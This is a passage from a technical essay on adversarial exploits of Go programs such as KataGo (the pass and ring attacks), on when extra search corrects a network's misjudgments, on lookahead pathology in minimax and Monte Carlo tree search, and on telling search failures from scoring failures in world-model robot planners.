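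The attacker took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. Those stones were dead by human standards, but under the computer rules they stopped the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed, and the attacker then passed too and won on the count.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and kept playing and won in the other three. After its last move in every game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.26.

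The position contained enough information for a good forecast. On the attacker's second-to-last move, the attacker's network predicted the score with a mean squared error of 3.18, a typical error of about 1.8 points. KataGo's network had a mean squared error of 49,742, a typical error of about 223 points on a board with 361 points. The attacker's network had the advantage of training on games like these.

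A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected to *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, arguing that KataGo would have won under the rules people actually use. The commenter held that the attack abused a technicality, and that KataGo lost because its developers had never meant it to play under the computer rules, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

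The second part of the objection is wrong, because KataGo had trained on the rules it lost under and was set to play by them. Its network receives the rules as an input, and its training covered many rule sets. Its creator, David Wu, told the researchers that rules like these made up at least a few percent of the training data and perhaps as much as 20%. KataGo has optional settings that make it pass in a more human way, but the researchers had switched them off.

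A human judge would have given KataGo most of the board, so its network was right about which stones were dead but wrong about how they would be scored. This was a real but narrow error, and a search of 32 or more visits per move was enough to remove it. That makes sense because the game was only one pass away from being scored as a loss.

The ring attack doesn't depend on the scoring rule. It wins by capturing stones during play, so human scoring would give the same result. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against a patched KataGo that could not pass until passing was harmless. In a sample of ten games at 4,096 visits on the team's page *Cyclic attack*, the attacker won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points. It lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points, and such large losses are expected because it gives up most of the board to set a single trap.

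### The same trap in other programs

Wang and colleagues then ran the ring attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and this attacker loses to novices. It was also at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponents' replies as if it were still playing KataGo.

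The low rates could mean that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge rings better than KataGo does, or only that the attacker's timing was wrong for them. Games played by a human, Pelrine, point to the second explanation, at least for Leela Zero. Pelrine studied the attacker's game records and then played the strategy himself, with no computer help during the games. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both it and KataGo at 100,000 visits. A person can adapt to the opponent, so Pelrine's higher success rate suggests that Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness.

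He first placed a small group where the program would encircle it, then surrounded the ring of encircling stones, and finally made the capture unavoidable before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the server, he won 14 of 15 games. In the fifteenth he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. In one of his wins, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but the program did not resign until move 237.

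Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine handicap stones, which the favoured side places on the board before play begins. A top professional with that head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026, the first such win by any professional, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He had lost the first game of the match and went on to win the third by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. The programs and conditions were different, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Still, an amateur who knew about the ring could win after giving a program nine stones, while the world's best player only narrowly beat a program of the same kind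 with a two-stone head start.

Other players have since repeated the ring attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy to the affected programs. Different teams built these programs, so a bug in KataGo's code is an unlikely cause. The programs share a general design, a neural network combined with tree search, and probably had similar training.

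### Too rare to learn

The simplest explanation is that the programs had hardly ever encountered such positions. Large rings are very rare in normal play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. They learned of it only after their attacker had begun to win with it.

The same explanation has been proposed for the passing case, where the boards look nothing like those from KataGo's games against itself. It fits the results of an experiment in which a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. With the patch against early passing, the same network lost none. Random play is very weak, but a program that trains against itself stops encountering it early in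 training.

For rings, the best evidence comes from a change in KataGo's training. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. Over the following months, the original attacker's win rate fell close to zero, although retrained attackers could still win. If so few games made that much difference, rings must have been even rarer, or much less varied, in the earlier training.

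Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Almost every Go position is new after a few dozen moves, and KataGo evaluates most new positions very well by generalizing from similar ones. Something must make that generalization fail when a group closes into a ring.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu hypothesizes that the network counts liberties in a way that works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. In KataGo's convolutional network, each layer combines the previous layer's results at each point with those at neighbouring points, so information crosses the board in short steps. To judge a long group, the network has to pass something like a running total from stone to stone.

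This can give the right answer in a group shaped like a line or a tree. Each stone adds its liberties to the total it receives and passes the result on, until the total reaches the end of the group. In a ring, which has no end, the total returns to the stone where it started, and if the network can't detect the repeat, it adds the same liberties again.

In a hypothetical ring of 16 stones with four liberties, a running count of liberties that moves one stone per step would reach the correct total of four after 16 steps, then eight after 32. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for two laps. If the opposing stones in the race have six liberties, the ring is lost with four but would be safe with eight. An error of this kind would make the network confident as well as wrong, because a group with many liberties is normally very safe.

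There is good evidence that the closed ring matters. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it while changing as little else as possible. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone. This altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the liberty counts, which groups were alive, or the best next moves. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently, and the same thing happened with a position built by hand. The change also showed up inside the network, mostly in a few channels of one layer.

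The results by board size support the same conclusion. The attacker had trained on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, but against KataGo with search it built rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it won only on those boards.

This evidence doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, because it would fit any mistake caused by a closed ring. The network could be misjudging eyes, for example. Players call an eye false if the opponent can cut off some of the stones around it and so force the group to fill it in. In a ring, those stones may stay connected the long way round, which makes the eye real even though it looks false. When Wu wrote training positions to correct the weakness, he varied the number of such eyes as well as the number of liberties, so he evidently thought that both could contribute to it.

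Two other facts don't fit well with the simplest version of the hypothesis. First, KataGo receives liberty counts as inputs, so it doesn't have to work them all out by passing totals along. This may not rule out the hypothesis, because a race also depends on how many liberties each side can gain or is forced to fill. Second, KataGo misjudged the group in Pelrine's game while the ring was still missing a stone. A running total should stop at a gap, unless the network treats stones that could easily connect as already connected, as human players usually do.

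A more direct test would be to train a small add-on to read a liberty count from the network's internal activity, then close a ring and see whether the count jumps. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a similar add-on to test what information about ladders networks encode, but did not use it to count the liberties of rings.

Their main experiment bears on a different part of the hypothesis, which is whether convolution is to blame. They compared a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that also contains transformer layers, in which any point on the board can draw information directly from any other. Both learned from the same million human games. The researchers then tested them on 24 games with rings, in two ways:

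| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting who ends up owning the ring's points | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the ring attacker, starting with a ring on the board | 70.44% | 23.91% |

In the first row, predictions run from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a network that always predicted 0, for "undecided", would have an error of exactly 1. The convolutional network's error was far higher, so it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid did about as well as always predicting 0. That improvement was enough to cut the losses by two thirds, but the hybrid was still far from evaluating rings accurately.

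Tseng and colleagues trained a program whose network uses a transformer instead of convolution, and it still lost to ring attacks. They concluded that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore. But the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues, which learned from human games without self-play, also misjudged rings badly. That small network may have lost some of its games through ordinary weakness, but weakness would hardly explain an error so much worse than "undecided". Large rings almost never appear in either human or self-play games, so their rarity fits both results better than self-play does. The architecture seems to affect how badly a network extends what it has learned. To separate the two influences, someone could train the hybrid by self-play on the full board and test it on the same 24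 games.

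## When does more search correct a wrong judgment?

More search made KataGo harder to beat with the ring attack, but the attack still won most games. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 million visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 82% over 50 games, and at 10 million it fell to 72% over another 50. Even a fast home computer needs over an hour per move to search 10 million visits. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% may be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be.

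Better judgment of rings is only one possible reason for the drop. The attacker predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo played without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. More search also makes KataGo less like the opponents the attacker trained against, and KataGo might form fewer rings. In a comparison using an older attacker, a version that ran KataGo's full search every time it had to predict a reply won all its games, so some of the protection evidently came from poor predictions. That method takes a lot of computation, because each prediction takes longer the more KataGo searches.

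To test judgment alone, Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win against best play. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and noted which move it ranked first. In the table below, an inconclusive move is one that delays the decision, such as a threat the opponent has to answer.

| Visits | Correct move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
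|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search didn't help every time. In one position, KataGo found the correct move at 50,000 visits but went back to an inconclusive one at 100,000. Still, more search clearly tended to help, and searching 500,000 visits is practical.

These positions came from the older attacker, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits. Wang and colleagues took five games in which the final attacker beat KataGo at 1 million visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo 1 billion visits to choose a move from that position, and it chose a losing move in all five games.

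About 300 times more search corrected most of the misjudgments in the first set, but 1,000 times more corrected none in the second. These results don't measure how often search succeeds on ring positions in general, because each set contains only positions from games that KataGo had already lost at some search setting. The second set therefore excluded most of the positions that a million visits could solve. A designer who measures the benefit of search on errors made with little search will probably overestimate how much it helps against an opponent that trained against more search.

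### How far away the capture is

Because KataGo's network usually misjudges the ring until just before the capture, its search gets better information only from lines that reach the capture or come close to it. The number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself therefore roughly measures how deep the search has to go before the evaluations become reliable.

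Wang and colleagues measured this distance in 25 games from each of two groups. It averaged 6.36 moves in the games with little search and 8.36 in games that KataGo lost at 10 million visits (p = 0.0143). If the search divided its visits equally among five plausible moves at each ply, searching two plies deeper would take 25 times as many visits.

The difference probably arose because the attacker learned to prepare captures further ahead as its training opponents searched more. Distances were measured only in games the attacker won, so the average would also rise if KataGo won the games with short distances at the higher setting. But that can't explain the whole difference. The attacker won 76.7% of the games at that setting, so even if the distance had been zero in every game it didn't win, the average over all of them would have been 6.41.

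With little search, KataGo could lose even when the distance was short. In six of the 25 low-search games, the capture came only three moves after the last chance, whereas the distance in the other group was always at least five. When the researchers tested those six positions separately, KataGo solved none at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. It failed on the sixth at 1 million visits but solved it at 2.5 million. Depth alone doesn't explain why a three-move sequence needed so many visits.

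### Moves that wait for thousands of visits

Part of the explanation may be that the search takes longer to try a move with a low prior, as it did with reply Y in the invented game tree. KataGo and Leela Zero delay such moves further by giving untried moves a lower starting value than in the example. They subtract β × √S from the position's average, where S is the sum of the priors of the moves already tried and β is a constant. Once the search has tried the moves with high priors, the others start at a disadvantage. This saves a lot of time in ordinary positions, where those other moves are nearly always bad.

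Suppose a program is about to lose a ring without knowing it. Its favourite move, elsewhere on the board, has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.95. The move that would rescue the ring has a prior of 0.001 and a starting value of 0.75, which corresponds to a β of about 0.21. With c = 1.5 and nearly all N visits going to the favourite, the two scores are:

- favourite: 0.95 + 1.5 × 0.9 × √N / (1 + N)
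- rescuing move: 0.75 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N

At 4,096 visits these come to 0.971 and 0.846, so the program has not yet tried the rescuing move. It first tries it after about 19,500 visits.

The term that contains the prior has to make up a difference of 0.20, and it grows only with the square root of N. Halving the prior therefore roughly quadruples the number of visits needed, to about 75,000. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the number is about 1.8 million.

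These are visits to one position, so if that position lies a few plies down the tree and receives a tenth of all simulations, the program needs ten times as many simulations in total. If the plan requires two unlikely moves, the visits needed to try the second begin to accumulate only after the search has started to visit the first.

Trying the rescuing move once may not be enough either. If the network already evaluates the ring as safe, rescuing it doesn't improve the evaluation, and the favourite keeps its value of 0.95 until the search also finds the capture that follows. Someone could test how much of the delay in the Go positions comes from low priors by raising the correct move's prior by hand and counting the visits KataGo then needs.

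### Late evidence in an average

In the invented tree, the average also responded slowly after the search found a refutation. The delay is longer after a long run of confident evaluations. If a move has 900 visits with an average of 0.99, and the next 100 visits all return 0, its average is still 0.89, and the program would report an 89% chance of winning. It would take 882 visits at 0 in total to bring the average down to 0.5.

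The choice of move lags further behind because it depends on visits. KataGo picks each move with a probability proportional to its visits raised to the power 1/τ, where τ controls the amount of randomness. With τ = 0.5, a move with 1,000 visits is 100 times as likely as one with 100 visits. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most-visited move.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe a program that played a move that its search had largely refuted. They trained their own version of AlphaZero on Go, then trained an opponent to exploit it. Like the first attacker against KataGo, this opponent won by getting the program to pass while behind on the computer's count. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the search didn't consider it until the very end of the game. The network then gave the position after the pass a value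 of 1.0, a certain win, although the pass lost.

With enough search, the value of passing fell, in one instance to 0.23, but AlphaZero still passed because that move had the most visits. If every evaluation had been either 1 or 0, an average of 0.23 would mean that 77% of them were losses. The rule of playing the most-visited move is meant to guard against outlying evaluations, but here it led the program to choose the wrong move. Playing the move with the highest average would have avoided the pass if any other move averaged above 0.23.

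Timbers and colleagues found an exploit at every search setting they tried in Go, though exploits took longer to learn as the number of simulations increased. Wang and colleagues say a later version of that work reports that the exploiter won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. In KataGo, 32 visits were enough to remove a very similar error, so the depth of a mistake evidently doesn't reliably indicate how much search is needed to correct it.

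### Traps a few plies deep

Chess is a cleaner test because short forced wins are easy to verify. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k search trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent can force a win within k plies. A minimax search of k + 1 plies before the bad move will always detect the trap. Such traps are fairly common. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 plies had a move that led into a trap of level 5 or less.

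They tested UCT, an older form of MCTS that uses no priors. It selects the move with the highest value of Q + c × √(ln N / n), in the same notation as PUCT. A move with no visits has an infinite score, so UCT tries every move once before repeating any. Low priors therefore can't explain what it misses.

UCT searched as many nodes as minimax needed to find each trap. Its values ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a move into a trap should have scored close to −1. In one position with a level-5 trap, the losing move scored −0.066 and UCT's top-ranked move scored −0.056. In another position, with a level-7 trap, the losing move scored +0.004 and the top-ranked move scored +0.011. In both cases, UCT scored the losing move only slightly below the move it ranked best.

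The researchers then started the search inside the trap, which forced every simulation through it. At level 3 the value soon fell to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15, even with ten times the nodes that minimax had needed, although some level-7 runs found the win. UCT spent much of its time searching too deep, with nearly 70% of it more than five plies down in the level-5 trap and nearly 95% more than seven plies down in the level-7 trap. The win requires an exact sequence of moves, and until the search concentrates on it, the first move in that sequence looks about as good as many others.

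Ramanujan and colleagues argued that such traps are rare in Go, where the result usually depends on territory across the whole board, and that this helps explain why MCTS succeeded there first. Rings seem to be an exception, because a single capture decides the game and can be three moves away. Programs such as Leela Chess Zero have since made MCTS competitive in chess by using strong networks, which can direct the search towards the right sequence of moves. This depends on the network detecting the danger, which KataGo's network usually fails to do with rings.

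### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In all but one of the cases so far, extra search was at worst wasted. The exception was Friedel's chess computer, which found the winning move in Kubbel's study and dropped it overnight. Around 1980, the computer scientists Beal, Nau and Pearl showed mathematically that looking further ahead can systematically make decisions worse, an effect now called lookahead pathology. Beal had hoped to prove the opposite and called the result "disappointing", as quoted by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko.

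A single step of minimax is enough to show the cause. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, consider a game with two moves per position and an evaluation function that mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, 10% of the time. The player to move needs only one winning move, so the position is lost only if both moves lose. If the errors are independent, looking one ply ahead gives:

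| The two positions one ply ahead | True result | How the search gets it wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both won | Won | It misreads both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| One won, one lost | Won | It misreads only the won one | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both lost | Lost | It misreads at least one | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

Without search, the chance of misjudging any position is 10%. Search lowers that chance in won positions but raises it in lost ones, where each additional move is another opportunity to mistake a loss for a win. With 35 moves instead of two, the chance of misjudging a lost position would be 97%.

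Errors can build up when this happens at every level. Suppose that each position with a winning move also has a losing one, and that the program has to choose between them. Repeating the one-ply calculation with a 10% error at the last ply gives the following chances of choosing the losing move:

| Search depth in plies | Chance of choosing the losing move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 26.8% |
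| 7 | 36.3% |
| 9 | 43.3% |

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, in an infinite class of game trees, decisions approach random choice as the search gets deeper, as long as it doesn't reach the end of the game. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves receive the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random.

Wilson and colleagues used the same arithmetic to design a remedy. Their search tracks the probability of error at each position and discards the deeper result whenever the evaluation function alone would be more reliable. In their two-ply example, this lowers the chance of misjudging the first position from 17.29% to 9.1%. In 10,000 artificial games with a 10% error rate, it was the only one of three methods that did not get worse with depth. But the method requires knowing how often the evaluation function is wrong, and a single average rate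 would hide kinds of positions that the function misjudges unusually often. It also cannot use alpha-beta pruning, so it searches less deeply in the same time.

### Why real games mostly escape

Chess programs have improved for decades by searching deeper, so something in real games must counteract the effect. The calculation above assumes that neighbouring positions have unrelated errors and that the evaluation function can return only "won" or "lost", and neither assumption holds in chess.

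Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, proposed in 1982 that the main difference is that positions one move apart usually have similar true values. Won and lost positions therefore come in clusters, and a single misjudged position is less likely to flip the result. Pearl doubted that real games have enough of this similarity and pointed instead to blunders that end the game early. When a search reaches a checkmate, the result there is certain, which makes the estimates higher in the search tree more reliable.

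Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, replaced "won" and "lost" with scores on a continuous scale and gave each position a score close to that of the position before it. In simulations, deeper search then led to fewer wrong choices. One reason is that the larger of two noisy scores varies less than either alone. The larger score also tends to be too high, which is the optimizer's curse, but taking the smaller score on the opponent's turn biases the result downward. Data from the chess program Crafty supported the assumption of similarity, since over 450,000 positions the score usually changed little from one move to the next. The pathology, in which deeper search leads to more wrong choices, returned when Luštrek squeezed all the scores into a range too narrow for neighbouring positions to differ naturally.

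*Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) offers a simpler explanation. More accurate evaluations deeper in the tree are enough to remove the pathology. This seems to fit the ring positions well, since the network's error disappears near the capture. It would also explain why search helped a lot when the capture was close and little when it was far away.

Wilson and colleagues point out that an evaluation function that is wrong about one position is likely to be wrong about the positions that follow it. If the error is the same in every position the search can reach, minimax passes it up the tree, and a 10% chance of error stays at 10% at any depth. This similarity between errors protects real games from pathology, but it also lets a blind spot persist through a lot of search. KataGo is in roughly this situation until its search gets close to the capture.

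*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combines several of these explanations. Pathology is most likely when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions differ sharply in value, and when the evaluation function has only a few possible scores. The paper also reports pathology in real positions from two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. So few games are pathological as a whole, but pathology does occur in parts of them. *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem in pathfinding, where one agent looks for a route and has no opponent.

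### The same effect in Monte Carlo tree search

Most of this work concerned minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT can also get worse with more search. They generated artificial games with different critical rates. When a player has a winning move, the critical rate is the probability that each of the other moves loses. It ranges from 0, where no move is wrong, to 1, where every move but one loses.

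One experiment measured how often UCT chose a correct first move in 500 games per setting, using between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell as the number of simulations increased, regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, it fell mainly when there were many moves per position and UCT explored widely. At 0.5, the decline almost disappeared.

Averaging can make a larger search less reliable even when the evaluations contain no errors. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, 100% of the positions one ply after the winning move are still wins, against 50% after the losing move. After another ply the shares are 50% and 25%. The gap halves with each ply, and after six plies the shares are 34.4% and 32.8%. A small search visits mostly early positions, where the two moves look very different, but a large search that spreads its visits widely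 adds so many late positions, where they look almost the same, that the average obscures the difference.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if UCT explores enough, even when it is given the true value of every position it visits. For 1,000 nodes, the proof requires an exploration constant c of at least about 8,500, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues had used 0.4. In the experiments, however, values much smaller than the proof requires often produced the same decline.

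It is less clear whether this decline affects real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess from deep Stockfish searches, and about 40–50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9. But they counted any positive score as a win and any negative score as a loss, so a move that turned a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage counted as a blunder. This probably inflated their estimates. Many other positions had rates below 0.1, and they did not demonstrate the decline in chess.

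They advise plotting the accuracy of decisions against the amount of search before relying on UCT in a new setting. Such a plot requires positions with known answers. The ten Go positions provide a small example, and an expert had to pick each one by hand after KataGo had lost the game.

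## Did the planner miss the good plan or misjudge it?

KataGo's results at different visit counts show how often it found the right move, but not whether its misses were search failures (it never tried the move) or scoring failures (it tried the move but misjudged it). *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two in simulated robots that plan with a learned model of the world. Because the robots were simulated, the researchers could also carry out the plans that the planner had rejected.

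### How the planner chooses its actions

A Go program has the rules built in, so it can compute exactly which position follows each move. A robot has no such rules for pushing a block or opening a door, but it can use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows a sequence of actions. Those predictions may be wrong, which adds a source of error that KataGo doesn't have.

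Most of the experiments used two public world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. In both, an image encoder turns each camera image into a grid of numerical features, and the world model predicts how those features and the robot's position will change, without predicting the images themselves.

In the task PushT, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position and then stop at a target of its own. The planner receives the goal as an image, together with the pusher's target position. A plan a consists of 30 small movements, and its cost is the distance between the predicted end and the goal:

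c(a) = ‖v(a) − v_goal‖² + 0.1 × ‖p(a) − p_goal‖²

Here v(a) stands for the predicted image features at the end of the plan and p(a) for the pusher's predicted state. A plan scores 0 if the model predicts that it will reach the goal exactly.

The planner looks for a cheap plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the outcome of each with the world model and compute its cost.
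3. Keep the ten cheapest, and fit the distribution to their mean and spread.
4. Draw 300 new sequences from the fitted distribution and continue for 30 rounds.

The robot then carries out the mean of the final distribution. CEM evaluates 9,000 candidates per plan, but most of them come from whichever region appeared to have low cost in the early rounds.

### Three measurements

The first test is to execute the candidate plans. On 64 PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues ran 900 of the 9,000 candidates for each task in the simulator. The candidate the planner scored best succeeded on 44 tasks. Only three of the other 20 tasks had a successful candidate among the 900, so better scoring of those candidates could have rescued at most three tasks.

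The second measurement is the known-solution probe. The researchers built each task from a recorded demonstration and used the end of the demonstration as the goal, so the demonstrated actions were certain to work. They then computed the cost of those actions exactly as the planner would have. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers score a reference translation with the model to find out whether the search missed it. If ā is the known solution and C is the set of candidates that the search tried, the rule for labelling a failure is:

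- search failure: c(ā) < min c(a) over all a in C
- scoring failure: c(ā) ≥ min c(a) over all a in C

In one PushT failure, the planner assigned a cost of 0.091 to the known solution and 0.33 to the lowest-cost recorded candidate. This was a search failure, because the planner would have ranked the known solution first if CEM had ever drawn it. The same was true of 17 of the 20 failures. The other three were the only failures in which one of the recorded candidates worked.

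The third measurement compares predicted and real outcomes. After running a plan, the researchers encoded the final camera image and computed the same cost from it. If the cost separates successes from failures when computed from real outcomes but not from predicted ones, the error is in the predictions, not in how the cost measures distance to the goal.

### Missed plans in two environments, misjudged plans in two others

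Jia and colleagues applied the probe in four environments, including Wall, where a dot has to pass through a door to reach its goal, and Metaworld, where a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and pushes objects. Another was RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, where the two world models used were trained on recordings of real robots.

| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
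| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The PushT rows come from 96 tasks whose demonstrations neither model had trained on. On these tasks, the researchers compared the known solution with all 9,000 candidates.

One Metaworld failure illustrates a scoring failure. The robot had to open a door, and the model predicted that CEM's lowest-cost plan would open it, at a cost of 0.79. In the simulator, the plan opened the door much less far than predicted, and its real cost was 1.67. The known solution opened the door, but the model gave it a cost of 1.00. Sampling the known solution would not have helped, because the planner would have ranked it below the plan that failed.

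With DINO-WM on Metaworld, the real cost separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but the predicted cost reached only 0.54. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a successful plan was paired with a failed one from the same task, the real cost ranked the successful plan first 98% of the time and the predicted cost 25% of the time. The predicted cost did worse than chance on these pairs because the failed plans included ones that CEM had chosen for their low predicted cost.

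Too much searching didn't cause the misjudgments. On 28 separate Metaworld tasks, the researchers cut CEM's budget to a tenth, or 450 cost evaluations, and still found no search failures, so plans that the model overrates must be easy to find on those tasks.

### A larger search and a worse model

If the labels are right, more search should help on PushT and do little on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates per round. For each task, they recorded how much the predicted and actual costs of the lowest-cost candidate changed, then computed the rank correlation between the two changes.

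| Setting | Successes, normal search | Successes, four times larger | Correlation of predicted and real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM (96 tasks) | 62 | 70 | 0.51 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM (96 tasks) | 68 | 70 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM (112 tasks) | 45 | 43 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM (112 tasks) | 27 | 34 | −0.02 |

The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks with either model, but the reduction had almost no relation to the real outcome. JEPA-WM's success count rose more on Metaworld than on PushT, but a gain of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The difference in correlations between the two environments is reliable only for DINO-WM.

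The label is also a poor guide to which failures a larger search will fix. On PushT, the larger search fixed about the same share of search failures (16 of 52) as scoring failures (3 of 10). The label is a much better predictor of what happens when someone supplies good candidates. When the researchers added 100 plans from similar demonstrations to CEM's final candidates, PushT successes rose from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 of the fixed failures had been labeled search failures. On Metaworld, the model ranked an added plan first in only one task with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM.

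The method that worked best on Metaworld did not use the model. Averaging the 30 most similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, whereas using the model to choose among the same 30 solved 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Averaging depended heavily on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and it solved only 13 tasks when the researchers selected demonstrations without that information.

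PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the labels might reflect the environment more than the model. To test this, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner the same and only reduced the model's precision, by rounding its predictor's weights to fewer bits. With DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22% of all failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. With JEPA-WM, the increase came at lower precision, reaching 73% at 4 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is the best evidence that prediction quality can determine the type of failure.

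The best remedy also changed with precision. On 96 new PushT tasks, starting DINO-WM's search from demonstrations solved 86 at full precision and none at 3 bits, while averaging solved 53 at both. The diagnosis explains this change, but a designer could have made the same choices in every setting by comparing the success rates of CEM and averaging.

### What a label leaves open

The probe requires a solution that is known to work, and designers often don't have one for the tasks that matter most. Executing the candidates requires a simulator that can be reset to the same starting point hundreds of times. Both tests are run after the failure, so neither can be used to warn a robot before it acts. The evidence for search failures is also limited to two simple two-dimensional tasks, and Jia and colleagues made the Metaworld tasks short enough for the planner to reach the goal. In the official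 version, the goal is 100 steps away, much further than the planner can predict.

A label also depends on how long the search ran. Adding candidates to C can lower the minimum cost but never raise it, so a longer search can change a search failure into a scoring failure by finding an overrated plan, but not the reverse. "Search failure" therefore means that the search had found neither the solution nor a bad plan that scores better than the solution. A longer search might still find such a bad plan first.

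### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Even a model whose errors average out to zero will overrate the plan the planner picks. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option can be expected to fall short of its estimate by that much.

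A short derivation shows how the effect grows with the number of plans. Suppose that N plans are equally good, and let X₁ to X_N be the amounts by which the model overrates each. The errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the largest X. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[max X]) ≤ E[exp(t × max X)] ≤ E[exp(tX₁)] + … + E[exp(tX_N)] = N × exp(σ²t²/2)

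The first step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the last uses a standard formula for the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max X] ≤ (ln N)/t + σ²t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives the full proof.

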